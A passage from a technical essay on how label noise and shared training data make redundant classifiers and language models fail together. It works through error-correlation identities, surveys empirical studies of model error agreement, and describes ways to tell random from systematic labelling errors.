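The identity gives the joint failure rate as the squared mean of θ plus its variance. The squared mean is 0.03² = 0.09% in all three cases. The variance is zero for the scattered flips, because every image has the same chance of failure. It is 0.81% for the cats, where θ is 30% on a tenth of the images and zero elsewhere, and 2.91% for the kittens, where θ is either 0 or 1. When one channel is wrong, the other repeats the error 3%, 30% and 100% of the time, respectively.

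The randomly mislabelled cats have no effect on averaging channels. They make interpolating channels fail together ten times as often as they would if the failures were independent, because the second channel is more likely to fail on the kind of image that the first got wrong.

More channels help only where θ is below one half. In place of the comparator, let an odd number N of interpolating channels, each trained on its own data, take a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for the vote's failure rate gives:

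| Wrong labels | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of all images, at random | 3% | 0.26% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 30% of cats, at random | 3% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0% |
| every kitten | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The last column matches the error rates of averaging channels, since a vote among many samplers recovers the most probable recorded label. Eckhardt and Lee proved the general version of the last row. Inputs on which more than half of all possible versions fail put a lower limit on the system's failure rate. Adding versions can make the system worse, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on those inputs. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a single version is wrong there 60% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong about 68% of the time.

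With all ten classes as labels, matching failures from the scattered flips would fall to 0.01%, because two samplers that are both wrong about an image would choose the same wrong class only one time in nine. The kittens would still cause matching failures on 3% of inputs if the annotators gave them all the same wrong class.

### Two channels that copy the same flip

The figures for scattered flips assume that each interpolating channel has its own labels. Developers often train both channels on one dataset, so both can learn the same accidental error.

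A simple example is the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. Two such classifiers with the same training data and similarity measure always pick the same neighbour, so they make the same errors, on 3% of inputs. If their similarity measures differ, one may pick a mislabelled neighbour and the other a correctly labelled one. Suppose they pick the same neighbour for half of all images. With scattered flips, they both fail on 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 0.09%, or about 1.5% of inputs, which is seventeen times the rate with separate labels.

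The identity can be extended to cover this. For a particular labelled dataset S, let θ_S(x) be the probability that a network trained on S is wrong about x, where the remaining chance comes from the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two training runs on S are independent once S is fixed, so they both fail on x with probability θ_S(x)². Averaging over inputs and over all the datasets that the same annotators might have produced gives

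P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var_x[θ(x)] + E_x[Var_S(θ_S(x))],

where θ(x) is now the average of θ_S(x) over datasets. The last term is new. It measures how much the failure rate on an input depends on which labels the annotators happened to get wrong. With separately labelled datasets it disappears, because one channel's bad luck tells nothing about the other's.

The new term is largest if the labels alone determine the answer, so that every run on S gives the same output. For the 3% example, the maximum values are:

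| Wrong labels | Squared mean | Variance over inputs | Luck of the shared labels, at most | Both wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of all images, at random | 0.09% | 0% | 2.91% | 3% |
| 30% of cats, at random | 0.09% | 0.81% | 2.10% | 3% |
| every kitten | 0.09% | 2.91% | 0% | 3% |

The upper limit is the same in all three cases, because two channels can't fail together more often than either fails alone. At that limit, the comparator is as useless against scattered flips in a shared dataset as it is against the kitten errors. The lower limit, 0.09% for the scattered flips, applies if training is random enough that a second run on the same labels is as independent of the first as a run on new labels would be.

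### Where trained networks fall between the limits

Nakkiran and Bansal report that for some classifiers, including neural networks and decision trees, retraining on the same data from a new random starting point had much the same effect as training on fresh data. That would put the joint failure rate of these classifiers near its lower limit. The observation is informal and includes no figures for shared flips. It can't apply to methods without randomness, such as kernel regression, where a second run on the same data produces the same model, so the joint failure rate is at its upper limit.

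*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of networks on three image datasets without adding label noise. The networks in each pair were of the same type and fitted their training labels almost perfectly. In some pairs, the two networks trained on separate halves of the data. In others, they trained on the same data and differed only in their starting weights or in the order of the examples. The pairs with shared data agreed only slightly more often, though the researchers had expected a much larger difference. Disagreement was typically 1 to 1.1 times the test error for separate data and 0.77 to 1 times for shared data.

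We can convert these rates into joint failures with the same counting we used for a model and a test label. If each network has error rate e, both are wrong on a share B of the inputs, and both give the same wrong answer on a share M, then they disagree on 2e − B − M of the inputs. B + M is therefore between 1 and 1.23 times e when the networks share data, and between about 0.9 and 1 times e when they don't. Since M can't exceed B, at least half of one network's errors coincide with the other's when they share data, and at least 45% do when they don't. Independent networks with an 8% error rate would share only 8% of their errors. So on ordinary data, most of the overlap doesn't come from sharing the labels.

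However, disagreement between training runs misses the errors caused by consistent mislabelling. Jiang and colleagues proved that the average disagreement equals the average test error if the ensemble of all training runs is well calibrated. Roughly, this means that among images that 70% of the runs classify as "animal", 70% do show animals. The kittens violate this condition with respect to the clean labels, because every run answers "object" and every image shows an animal. Two networks would never disagree about a kitten, so a developer who used disagreement to estimate the networks' error would get zero instead of 3%.

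Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall ran a more direct test in *United We Stand* (2023). They flipped labels at random, trained five networks on the resulting dataset, and counted how many networks gave each wrong answer on test images. In many settings, most wrong answers came from only one or two of the five, so a network chosen at random from the other four would repeat such an answer at most one time in four. On harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, more of the wrong answers came from a majority of the networks.

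Their accuracy figures can also be compared with what independent errors would produce. The table's "independent" column gives the error of a five-network vote if each network erred independently at its measured rate, with the same probability on every input. The last column counts each network's predictions from all training epochs instead of just the last. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same, so both have two labels.

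| Dataset | Labels flipped | One network's error | Vote of five | Vote of five, if independent | Vote over all epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 14.6% | 9.9% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 32.3% | 21.5% | 6% | 10.0% |
| QNLI | 20% | 14.0% | 12.7% | 2% | 11.0% |
| QNLI | 40% | 25.5% | 25.4% | 11% | 17.5% |
| QQP | 20% | 14.3% | 11.9% | 2% | 11.2% |
| QQP | 40% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

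On CIFAR-10, the vote removed about a third of the errors. It removed much less on the text tasks and almost none on QNLI with 40% of labels flipped, so the five networks in that last case must have made mostly the same mistakes.

Some inputs are hard for every network, which explains part of the overlap regardless of label noise. But the last column suggests that the shared flips also contributed. In most rows, the networks gave better answers earlier in training, before they fitted the wrong labels. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped, including those earlier answers in the vote removed more than half of the errors that remained after the final vote. When errors appear late in training and remain after a vote, several networks have learned the same ones, and the most obvious cause is the random flips in their common dataset.

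Adding more networks left many shared errors in place. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, Stern and colleagues kept adding networks until accuracy stopped rising, at 84.2%. On most of the 15.8% of test images still misclassified, the most common answer among networks trained on that dataset must be wrong. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-34 trained on the official labels misclassified about 7% of the test images. If Stern and colleagues' networks are comparable, roughly half of the persistent errors come from the noise.

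Network size probably matters too. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) maps decision regions, the sets of inputs to which a network gives the same answer. Repeated runs of one architecture produced very similar regions, particularly for wide networks, which have many units per layer. Near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit all its training labels, the regions broke into many small fragments that differed from run to run. Very narrow and very wide networks had far fewer fragments and agreed much better between runs. Two networks near the threshold would thus tend to make different errors, while two very wide ones would tend to make the same errors. The maps don't show how much of that agreement comes from wrong labels.

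None of these experiments measured how often two networks repeat a particular flip, and their noise rates were far above 3%. On this evidence, image classifiers fall somewhere between the limits, and the text classifiers trained with heavy noise fall close to the upper one. A developer who trains both channels on one dataset can't assume 0.09% without measuring it.

### A channel that cannot represent the error

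Consistent mislabelling doesn't always produce a matching failure. The kittens defeat both channels only if both can tell kittens from other cats.

Suppose channel A recognises kittens and has learned to call them objects, while channel B recognises cats but can't tell young ones from old ones. To B, the kitten labels look like random noise that marks 30% of cats as "object". If B averages, it answers "animal" for every cat, and the comparator reports a difference on each kitten. If B interpolates, it calls about 30% of cats objects regardless of age, so it makes the same error as A on only that fraction of the kittens.

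| What channel B can recognise | Wrong labels in that group | Both wrong, B averaging | Both wrong, B interpolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| kittens | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| cats, but not kittens | 30% | 0% | 0.9% |
| animals, but not cats | 5% | 0% | 0.15% |

For channels of different kinds, the variance in the identity becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different channels may fail together less often than independent ones would. In the table's last row, A and an interpolating B are each wrong on 3% of all inputs, but the covariance is only 0.06%.

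The fully connected network in Nakkiran and Bansal's cat experiment is a real example of a channel that can't represent the error, since it can't reliably tell cats from dogs. Early stopping also removed the cat effect, but it wouldn't help with the kittens. A network that can recognise kittens would still learn the wrong answer if stopped early, because the training data has no correct kitten labels.

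This protection makes the two channels disagree often. The fully connected network has an 8% error rate when separating animals from objects. If it made errors at that rate on kittens and on other images alike, it and A would both be wrong on 0.24% of inputs instead of 3%, but the comparator would report a difference on 10.5% of inputs. A car that slowed down for every such difference would be unusable.

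A coarse channel also helps only while the wrong labels are a minority within the group it lumps together. If kittens made up 60% of the cats, a B that averages would call every cat an object. It would be wrong on 10% of all images, and both channels would still fail on every kitten.

A network with a different architecture may still detect the mislabelled feature. Somepalli and colleagues found that changing the architecture visibly changes the decision regions. But *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) tracked which training examples several networks classified correctly in each epoch, and found that networks with different architectures still agreed. Two modern image networks with different architectures would presumably both recognise a person on a scooter. To rely on one channel being unable to detect the feature, developers would have to know which feature the annotators got wrong, and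 then they could correct the labels.

### What "only systematic noise" gets right and wrong

The claim holds for averaging channels that have plenty of data, on inputs whose class is undisputed. These channels fail together only where the most probable recorded label is wrong, and there they all fail, however many there are. This makes the mislabelled kittens far more dangerous than scattered flips at the same rate, and a second dataset labelled under the same guideline doesn't help.

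Even for these channels, "systematic" is too broad. The wrong labels on 30% of the cats also follow a pattern, but averaging channels still classify every cat correctly. A pattern in the labels causes matching failures only if it changes the most probable label for some group of inputs that both channels recognise.

Random label flips can also make interpolating channels fail together. If the channels train on separately labelled data, this happens occasionally, at about the rate expected if their failures were independent. If they share a dataset, random flips can cause matching failures at up to the full noise rate, and Stern and colleagues' results on text suggest that real networks can come close. These flips are random in the machine-learning sense, but one that both channels have copied produces a common-cause failure.

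How often two channels fail together depends on how much the chance of failure varies from one input to another, among networks trained on the labels that the channels use. Knowing whether the noise is random or systematic is therefore not enough to determine how often they fail together. Labelling the data twice, with separate annotators for each channel, removes the variation due to random labelling errors but not the variation due to the labelling guideline.

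## Measured error agreement between models and what it can be attributed to

Most measurements of shared errors come from language models answering multiple-choice questions. Researchers use several measures, and different measures can rank the same two pairs of models in opposite order.

Suppose detectors A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 image patches. The joint error rate is the share of patches that both get wrong. To correlate their errors, write a 1 for each patch that a detector gets wrong and a 0 for each that it gets right, then calculate the correlation between the two columns. Zero means that they fail independently. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, corrects for chance in a similar way:

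k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of inputs on which both detectors are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent detectors of the same accuracy. For two detectors with 90% accuracy, c_exp is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%.

These measures ignore which wrong answer each detector gave. Agreement when both are wrong fills that gap, since it is the share of coincident failures that are also matching failures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two ideas in a measure called CAPA. It uses the formula for k, but c_obs counts only identical answers, weighted by the probability that each model gives them, and c_exp assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. Here are four possible pairs of detectors with three classes:

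| Errors of the pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Correlation, and k | Agreement when both wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| often on the same patch, rarely the same answer | 40 | 8 | 0.33 | 20% | 0.18 |
| often on the same patch, usually the same answer | 40 | 36 | 0.33 | 90% | 0.33 |
| rarely on the same patch, usually the same answer | 10 | 9 | 0 | 90% | 0.02 |

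The correlation and k are equal here because both detectors have the same error rate. A comparator misses only the cases where both detectors make the same error, and the rate of those cases is the joint error rate times the agreement when both are wrong. Pairs with 90% agreement can therefore miss 3.6% of patches or 0.9%, depending on how often both detectors are wrong. An engineer can't work out how much redundancy is left from a study that reports only agreement.

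### Three studies from 2025

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used several hundred language models' answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models agreed when both were wrong. The last two rows below come from their regression, which estimates how agreement changes with the models' characteristics.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
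| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Measured agreement, average over pairs | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random answers would. Sharing a base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 points on Hugging Face. In an extreme case on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two, but agreement that close suggests a common origin, so buying from different companies doesn't guarantee models with separate origins.

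The random baseline makes the evidence for shared error look stronger than it is, because people who write exam questions choose plausible wrong options, and even unrelated models will often pick the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and may attract the more accurate models.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. They also trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. The strong model gained more on tasks where its errors differed from its teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap. This result bears directly on label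 noise because the teacher's mistakes were the student's wrong labels, but a student that resembles its teacher also has less to learn from it. Goel and colleagues note that establishing cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

The third study is closer to the case of two detectors trained on one dataset. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), from the insurer Munich Re, trained several kinds of model on the same data. For CIFAR-10 they used 2,000 training images and 500 test images, and chose not to optimise accuracy, to save computation and get more varied errors. Two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, as did two methods based on decision trees. The convolutional networks' errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models, although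 all were trained on the same 2,000 labels.

So shared labels were not enough to make different kinds of model produce correlated errors. It is unclear how much the labels contributed, because the study has no comparison group trained on separate labels. Models trained on so little data also make many errors that a finished detector would not. Eight language models fine-tuned on one set of financial news had more widespread error correlations. The researchers attribute these to the models' common transformer architecture, though the models' pretraining texts probably overlap too.

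The paper also correlates the average error rates of models fine-tuned from the same base on different datasets. These correlations show that a base model that does well on one task tends to do well on another, but they don't measure failures on particular inputs.

### Inputs that are hard for any model

Image classifiers with very different designs can fail on the same inputs. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten models on classifying the pixels of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light for each pixel. In one set of training runs, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all from two classes that the models confused because of their spectra. All ten missed 1,156 of these pixels again in each of four more sets of runs with different random starting points. The average overlap between two models' misclassified pixels was 0.471 across all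 ten models and 0.537 among the four strongest.

*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin images that every model in its comparison misclassified. If all images were equally hard, chance would have produced between zero and three such images. The researchers compared the models with expert dermatologists to separate difficult images from faults in the networks. The paper's subtitle attributes the errors to "intrinsic ambiguity" in the images. That is plausible, but experts would also disagree with the recorded diagnosis if it were wrong.

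The variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's identity applies to both studies, since any input that most models fail on raises the joint error rate. But input difficulty may explain little of how error agreement changes with accuracy, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity between models on harder questions.

Questions can also be difficult because a wrong answer is tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions. Weak models in the vote could also pull its accuracy below the best model's, even without shared misconceptions, so the gap alone doesn't measure shared error.

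Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for the fact that some wrong answers attract many models. They ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, and for each pair they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. They then measured the agreement beyond this baseline on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They also compared the models' free-form writing, produced from a separate set of prompts, by the patterns a compression program can exploit. Agreement beyond the baseline averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Models therefore still share errors after the correction, but much less than the raw agreement suggests. Question difficulty may explain part of the remaining agreement, since the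 baseline assumes that each model's failures fall independently across questions.

A single model doesn't repeat all of its errors either. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models that accept images followed a path and reported a sequence of colours, three times each. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Two different models would presumably agree less often.

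The way a test is run can also create shared structure in errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable structure in one model's errors when each answer was drawn independently. Structure appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and this pattern depended on one small model.

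### Shared training data and pretraining

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether sharing components makes models fail the same people. They divided the observed rate at which all models fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. For two detectors that are each wrong 10% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, this ratio is 4. On three datasets used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio.

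That result fits the idea that shared labels produce shared failures, but shared examples could also produce them, even with perfect labels. It also differs from what Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found, since their image networks agreed only slightly more when trained on the same data. The two experiments used different data and models, and neither varied the label noise.

Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues found that training only a small classifier on top of a frozen model led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the whole model. This makes sense if the frozen model discards a distinction that the classifiers trained on it need. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture from a transformer to Mamba, a different type of language model, may not be enough to increase diversity.

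Pretraining on similar text can also act like label noise. A language model learns to predict the next word, so a misconception repeated across the web is the most probable continuation in its training data, just as "background" is the most probable label for a person on a scooter. None of the three 2025 studies measured how often their models' shared errors appear in the pretraining text.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the clearest figures for recent commercial models. It tested language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On the RewardBench test, the errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. The correlation between frontier judges and open-weight judges, whose weights anyone can download, averaged only 0.07. By the usual formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), six frontier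 judges with an average correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the correlation.

### Correct answers scored as shared errors

Wrong answer keys can produce this trend even when models share no errors. If the recorded answer is wrong and two models both give the right one, the test marks both as wrong and counts this as a shared error.

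Take a test with four options in which 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. Suppose the models' true errors are independent of each other and of the key, and spread evenly over the wrong options. Their true errors then have a correlation of zero, and they agree on a third of the questions that both get wrong. The test would report:

| True error of each model | Recorded error | Correlation of recorded errors | Agreement when both are marked wrong |
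|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 0.04 | 37% |
| 20% | 24% | 0.14 | 55% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.47 | 91% |

Two models with 5% error rarely both fail on a question whose answer key is correct. When the key is wrong, both give the true answer about 90% of the time, and the test counts this as a shared error. Almost every shared error recorded is therefore a case where both models were right. This effect grows with accuracy, so wrong keys alone would make more accurate models appear to share more errors. The measures used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues can't rule out wrong keys as the cause of the trend both studies found, though this doesn't prove that they caused it.

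Wrong labels could matter for the frontier judges, which score about 89% on RewardBench. If their true errors were independent, wrong labels on 5.6% of the pairs would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.42. The same wrong labels would also make the frontier judges' errors correlate with those of the open-weight judges. For that correlation to stay at 0.07, the open-weight judges would have to be right only about 60% of the time. Label errors can't explain the whole pattern unless the open-weight judges are that weak.

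In direct checks, the size of the effect varies a great deal between tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their average errors per question had a correlation of 0.827, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error per question by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main cause of the shared error.

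On ImageNet, by contrast, most of the labels that all of Guo's classifiers rejected were wrong. Good classifiers rarely all fail on an image unless something is wrong with the image or its label, whereas small models often make real mistakes on estimation questions.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found similar cases in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. On one question, all four models answered D, but the answer key listed B. The comparison covered 46 questions, so the paper treats the finding as exploratory. It mentions shared misconceptions and flawed questions as possible causes.

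Agreement between models can help find wrong labels, but it can't confirm them. Volkov and colleagues used agreement between two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, to estimate that test sets derived from ImageNet have 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's error rate. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) altered images that models had misclassified. In one group of tests, a model kept its wrong answer 61% of the time if at least three-quarters of the other models had given it too, and 27% of the time if at most a quarter had. A stable answer shared by many models may be correct or may come from a common bias, and the paper warns that its result can't establish which labels are correct.

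### Studies that varied the noise

Kim, Goel, Li and their colleagues measured existing models or ones they had trained, but did not vary the kind of label noise. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) did vary it, but with only one classifier, so it doesn't show whether another would make the same mistakes. It estimates that flipping 3.5% of the training labels at random would lower accuracy by 0.1 points, and that flipping them between easily confused options would lower it by 1.3 points. The held-out labels came from the same source as the training labels, so they contained the same kind of error. An independent labeller disagreed with 37 of the held-out labels, and about 15 of the classifier's 140 errors were on those 37.

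Stern and colleagues come closest. They trained groups of five networks on randomly flipped labels and on labels in which all of a class's errors went to one other class. The table compares the two kinds of noise, and its last column again gives the error the vote would have if the networks erred independently.

| CIFAR-10 labels | One network's error | Vote of five | Vote of five, if independent |
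|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flipped, any wrong class | 14.6% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| 20% flipped, one wrong class | 16.9% | 11.6% | 4% |
| 40% flipped, any wrong class | 32.3% | 21.5% | 6% |
| 40% flipped, one wrong class | 40.3% | 36.0% | 32% |

At 20% noise, voting removed just under a third of the errors, whether labels were flipped at random or to one class. At 40%, it still removed a third under random flips but only a ninth under flips to one class. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, where voting removed a fifth of the errors under both kinds of flip at 20% noise. At 40%, it removed a fifth under random flips and a ninth under flips to one class.

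This result shows that patterned noise weakens a vote, but leaves open whether it makes networks share more errors. The last column suggests that the vote could weaken without shared errors. When all the wrong votes go to one class, five networks that are each wrong 40% of the time gain little from voting even if they err independently. All five networks also trained on the same labels, so there is no comparison with networks trained on separately labelled data.

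### The missing experiment

An experiment that could attribute shared errors to label noise would cross three factors.

- **Kind of noise.** Clean labels, uniform flips, flips to one wrong class, and a recognisable group in each class that is wholly mislabelled, all but the clean labels with the same noise rate.
- **Data.** Both networks train on the same labelled images, or on the same images with the labels drawn separately for each network, or on different images altogether. Comparing the first two arrangements isolates the accidents of labelling, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of shared images. Every network should get the same number of images, for example 25,000 from CIFAR-10.
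- **Training.** The researchers save each network at several points, from early stopping until it fits every label.

Measuring agreement at only two stages of training would not be enough. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn correctly labelled examples in much the same order but memorise wrong labels at different times. The networks' agreement on the training set therefore falls while they memorise the noise, and may rise again later. Two networks saved midway through memorisation could look more independent than they would at the end of training.

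If the networks behave like the ideal averaging and interpolating channels, then at a noise rate of 10% with ten classes, the matching failures caused by the noise should be:

| Kind of noise | Averaging, same or separate labels | Interpolating, separate labels | Interpolating, same labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform flips | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| flips to one wrong class | 0% | 1% | 1% to 10% |
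| a recognisable tenth of each class | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The main reason to run the experiment is that theory gives no single value for the ranges in the last column. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) derives how much shared label noise contributes to the correlation between models trained on the same data. Under certain conditions, this contribution stays bounded however long training continues. The result applies to models that predict a number, so it doesn't predict how often two image classifiers would reproduce the same flipped label.

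The results would also show how far to trust a comparator that reports no difference. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) gives a formula for the share of correct labels among those that match a network's answers. The same formula gives the chance that two interpolating networks trained on separate labels are right when they agree. With ten classes and 40% noise, that chance is 95% under uniform flips and 69% under flips to one class. Early stopping should bring both figures close to 100%, apart from errors unrelated to the noise.

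The experiment would take modest computation by current standards. Four kinds of labels and three data arrangements make twelve combinations, but only eleven are distinct because redrawing clean labels changes nothing. Training ten pairs for each of the eleven would require 220 networks, far fewer than the 1,500 that Lim and colleagues trained.

Several annotators would have to verify the test labels without using the training guideline or any model's suggestions. At least 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong. Two accurate networks would both give the true class for most of those images and so appear to fail in the same way, at about five times the 0.1% rate of matching failures predicted for uniform flips. Subtracting the matching failures of pairs trained on clean labels removes part of these apparent failures and much of the failure due to difficult images. The rest remains because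 noisy training also changes how often networks give the true answer on those images.

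## Telling the kinds of noise apart in a dataset, and what each remedy does

Until someone runs that experiment, developers have to judge the risk of matching failures from their own labels, and they usually know the noise rate. A 3% rate could come from random slips on every kind of image, random mistakes on 30% of the cats, or a rule that mislabels every kitten, but only the kitten rule makes averaging channels fail together.

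Breaking the error rate down by class helps only a little in identifying the kind of noise. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 labels of a standard set of scanned documents made public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. That spread rules out uniform noise, but the figure for letters could come from staff who mixed up letters and memos at random or from staff who always filed one recognisable kind of page under "letter".

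A good model's score also hints at the kind of noise. If the errors were uniform, no model could match the recorded labels of new pages more than about 89.5% of the time, but LayoutLLM, a leading document model, reports 98.8%. It disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels, so if the test pages are as noisy as the rest, it repeats nearly nine in ten of the wrong ones. Something on the pages must predict the errors, though not necessarily the pages' content. Larson and Leach found near-duplicates in the training data for 35.2% of the test pages, and identification codes stamped on the pages are enough to classify them with 69% accuracy.

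*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) proposes as a rule of thumb that error rates above 20% probably come from defective guidelines rather than careless annotators. A rate that high is a good reason to reread the guideline, but it is worth rereading at low rates too, because the guideline that omitted people on scooters produced a noise rate of 2%.

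### Relabelling the wrong examples

A more direct test is to see whether the same mistake happens again:

1. A reviewer who doesn't rely on the annotation guideline checks a random sample of labels and picks out the wrong ones.
2. New annotators, with the same training and instructions as the original ones, label those examples without seeing the old label.
3. The developers count how often the same wrong label returns.

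For an input x of class i with wrong label j, the chance of a repeat is T_ij(x). Averaged over all wrong labels, that gives

return rate = E[Σ_j T_ij(x)²] / E[Σ_j T_ij(x)],

where the sums run over the wrong labels only. The denominator is the noise rate, and the numerator is the chance that two annotators make the same mistake on the same input.

| Noise | New annotator is wrong | Same wrong label returns | Expected repeats in 20 |
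|---|---|---|---|
| uniform, 3%, ten classes | 3% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 30% of cats recorded as dogs | 30% | 30% | 6 |
| 95% of scooter riders recorded as background | 95% | 95% | 19 |

The value in the first row is so low because the new annotator has to make an error, which happens 3% of the time, and then choose the same one of nine wrong classes. Twenty mislabeled examples are enough to tell these three cases apart. At a noise rate of 3%, the reviewer has to check about 670 labels to find that many.

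Multiplying the return rate by the noise rate gives an estimate of matching failures for interpolating channels that learn from separately labelled data.

Real datasets mix several kinds of noise, and an average can hide the mixture. A return rate of 30% could come from a steady 30% confusion, or from a dataset in which three errors in ten follow a rule and the rest are uniform slips. Relabelling each wrong example five times tells them apart:

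| Wrong label returns | Steady 30% confusion | 30% rule, 70% slips |
|---|---|---|
| never | 17% | 69% |
| one to four times | 83% | 1% |
| all five times | 0.2% | 30% |

The CIFAR-10N labels allow a rough version of this test, since three workers labelled every image. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and all three gave the same wrong answer on about half a percent of images. So when one worker was wrong, both of the others repeated the mistake about 3% of the time. If the noise were uniform with the same 18% error rate, they would repeat it 0.04% of the time.

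### Annotators who share a guideline

The test works only if the reviewer in the first step does not follow the annotators' guideline. A reviewer who follows it will approve every scooter rider labelled "background", so those riders never enter the sample. The test then runs only on the remaining accidental errors, finds almost no repeats, and indicates random noise even though one region is consistently mislabelled.

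The annotators in the second step need the original guideline. If they work from a corrected one, they won't repeat the scooter error, and it will again look like a slip.

Agreement between annotators is weak evidence that their labels are correct, for the same reason. Two annotators who each wrongly label 95% of scooter riders as background agree on 90.5% of them. On blurred pedestrians, where each chooses the wrong one of two labels 30% of the time, they agree on only 58%, although the most common label is right. Anyone who judged quality by agreement would trust the scooter labels and send the pedestrian labels back.

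Before releasing their documents, Larson and Leach had to find the ones that contained sensitive personal data. On two related collections, five annotators agreed on which documents did, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.918 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is complete agreement). The annotators had instructions not to record names, and they would have agreed about as well even if that was a bad rule.

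Some datasets have no labeling guideline. RVL-CDIP came without definitions of its 16 categories, so Larson and Leach had to write them before they could count errors. Of the 1,000 pages they sampled from each category, 88 in "budget" and 38 in "invoice" were scanned checks. They assigned checks to "budget" because checks were more common there. By that rule, about 30% of the checks in the two categories are mislabeled, and a network that averages the labels still gets checks right. If checks belonged in "invoice" instead, 70% would be mislabeled and the same network would get every check wrong.

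### Confident learning, step by step

Reviewing labels by hand is expensive, so developers often have a model pick out the suspicious ones. The best-known method is confident learning, which also produced the list of suspect labels for the ImageNet audit. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Split the dataset into parts (four in their experiments). Train a network on all but one part and apply it to the part left out, until every example has class probabilities from a network that didn't train on it.
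2. For each class, compute a threshold: the average probability of that class over the examples that carry its label.
3. Assign each example to the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several, take the one with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave it out of the count.
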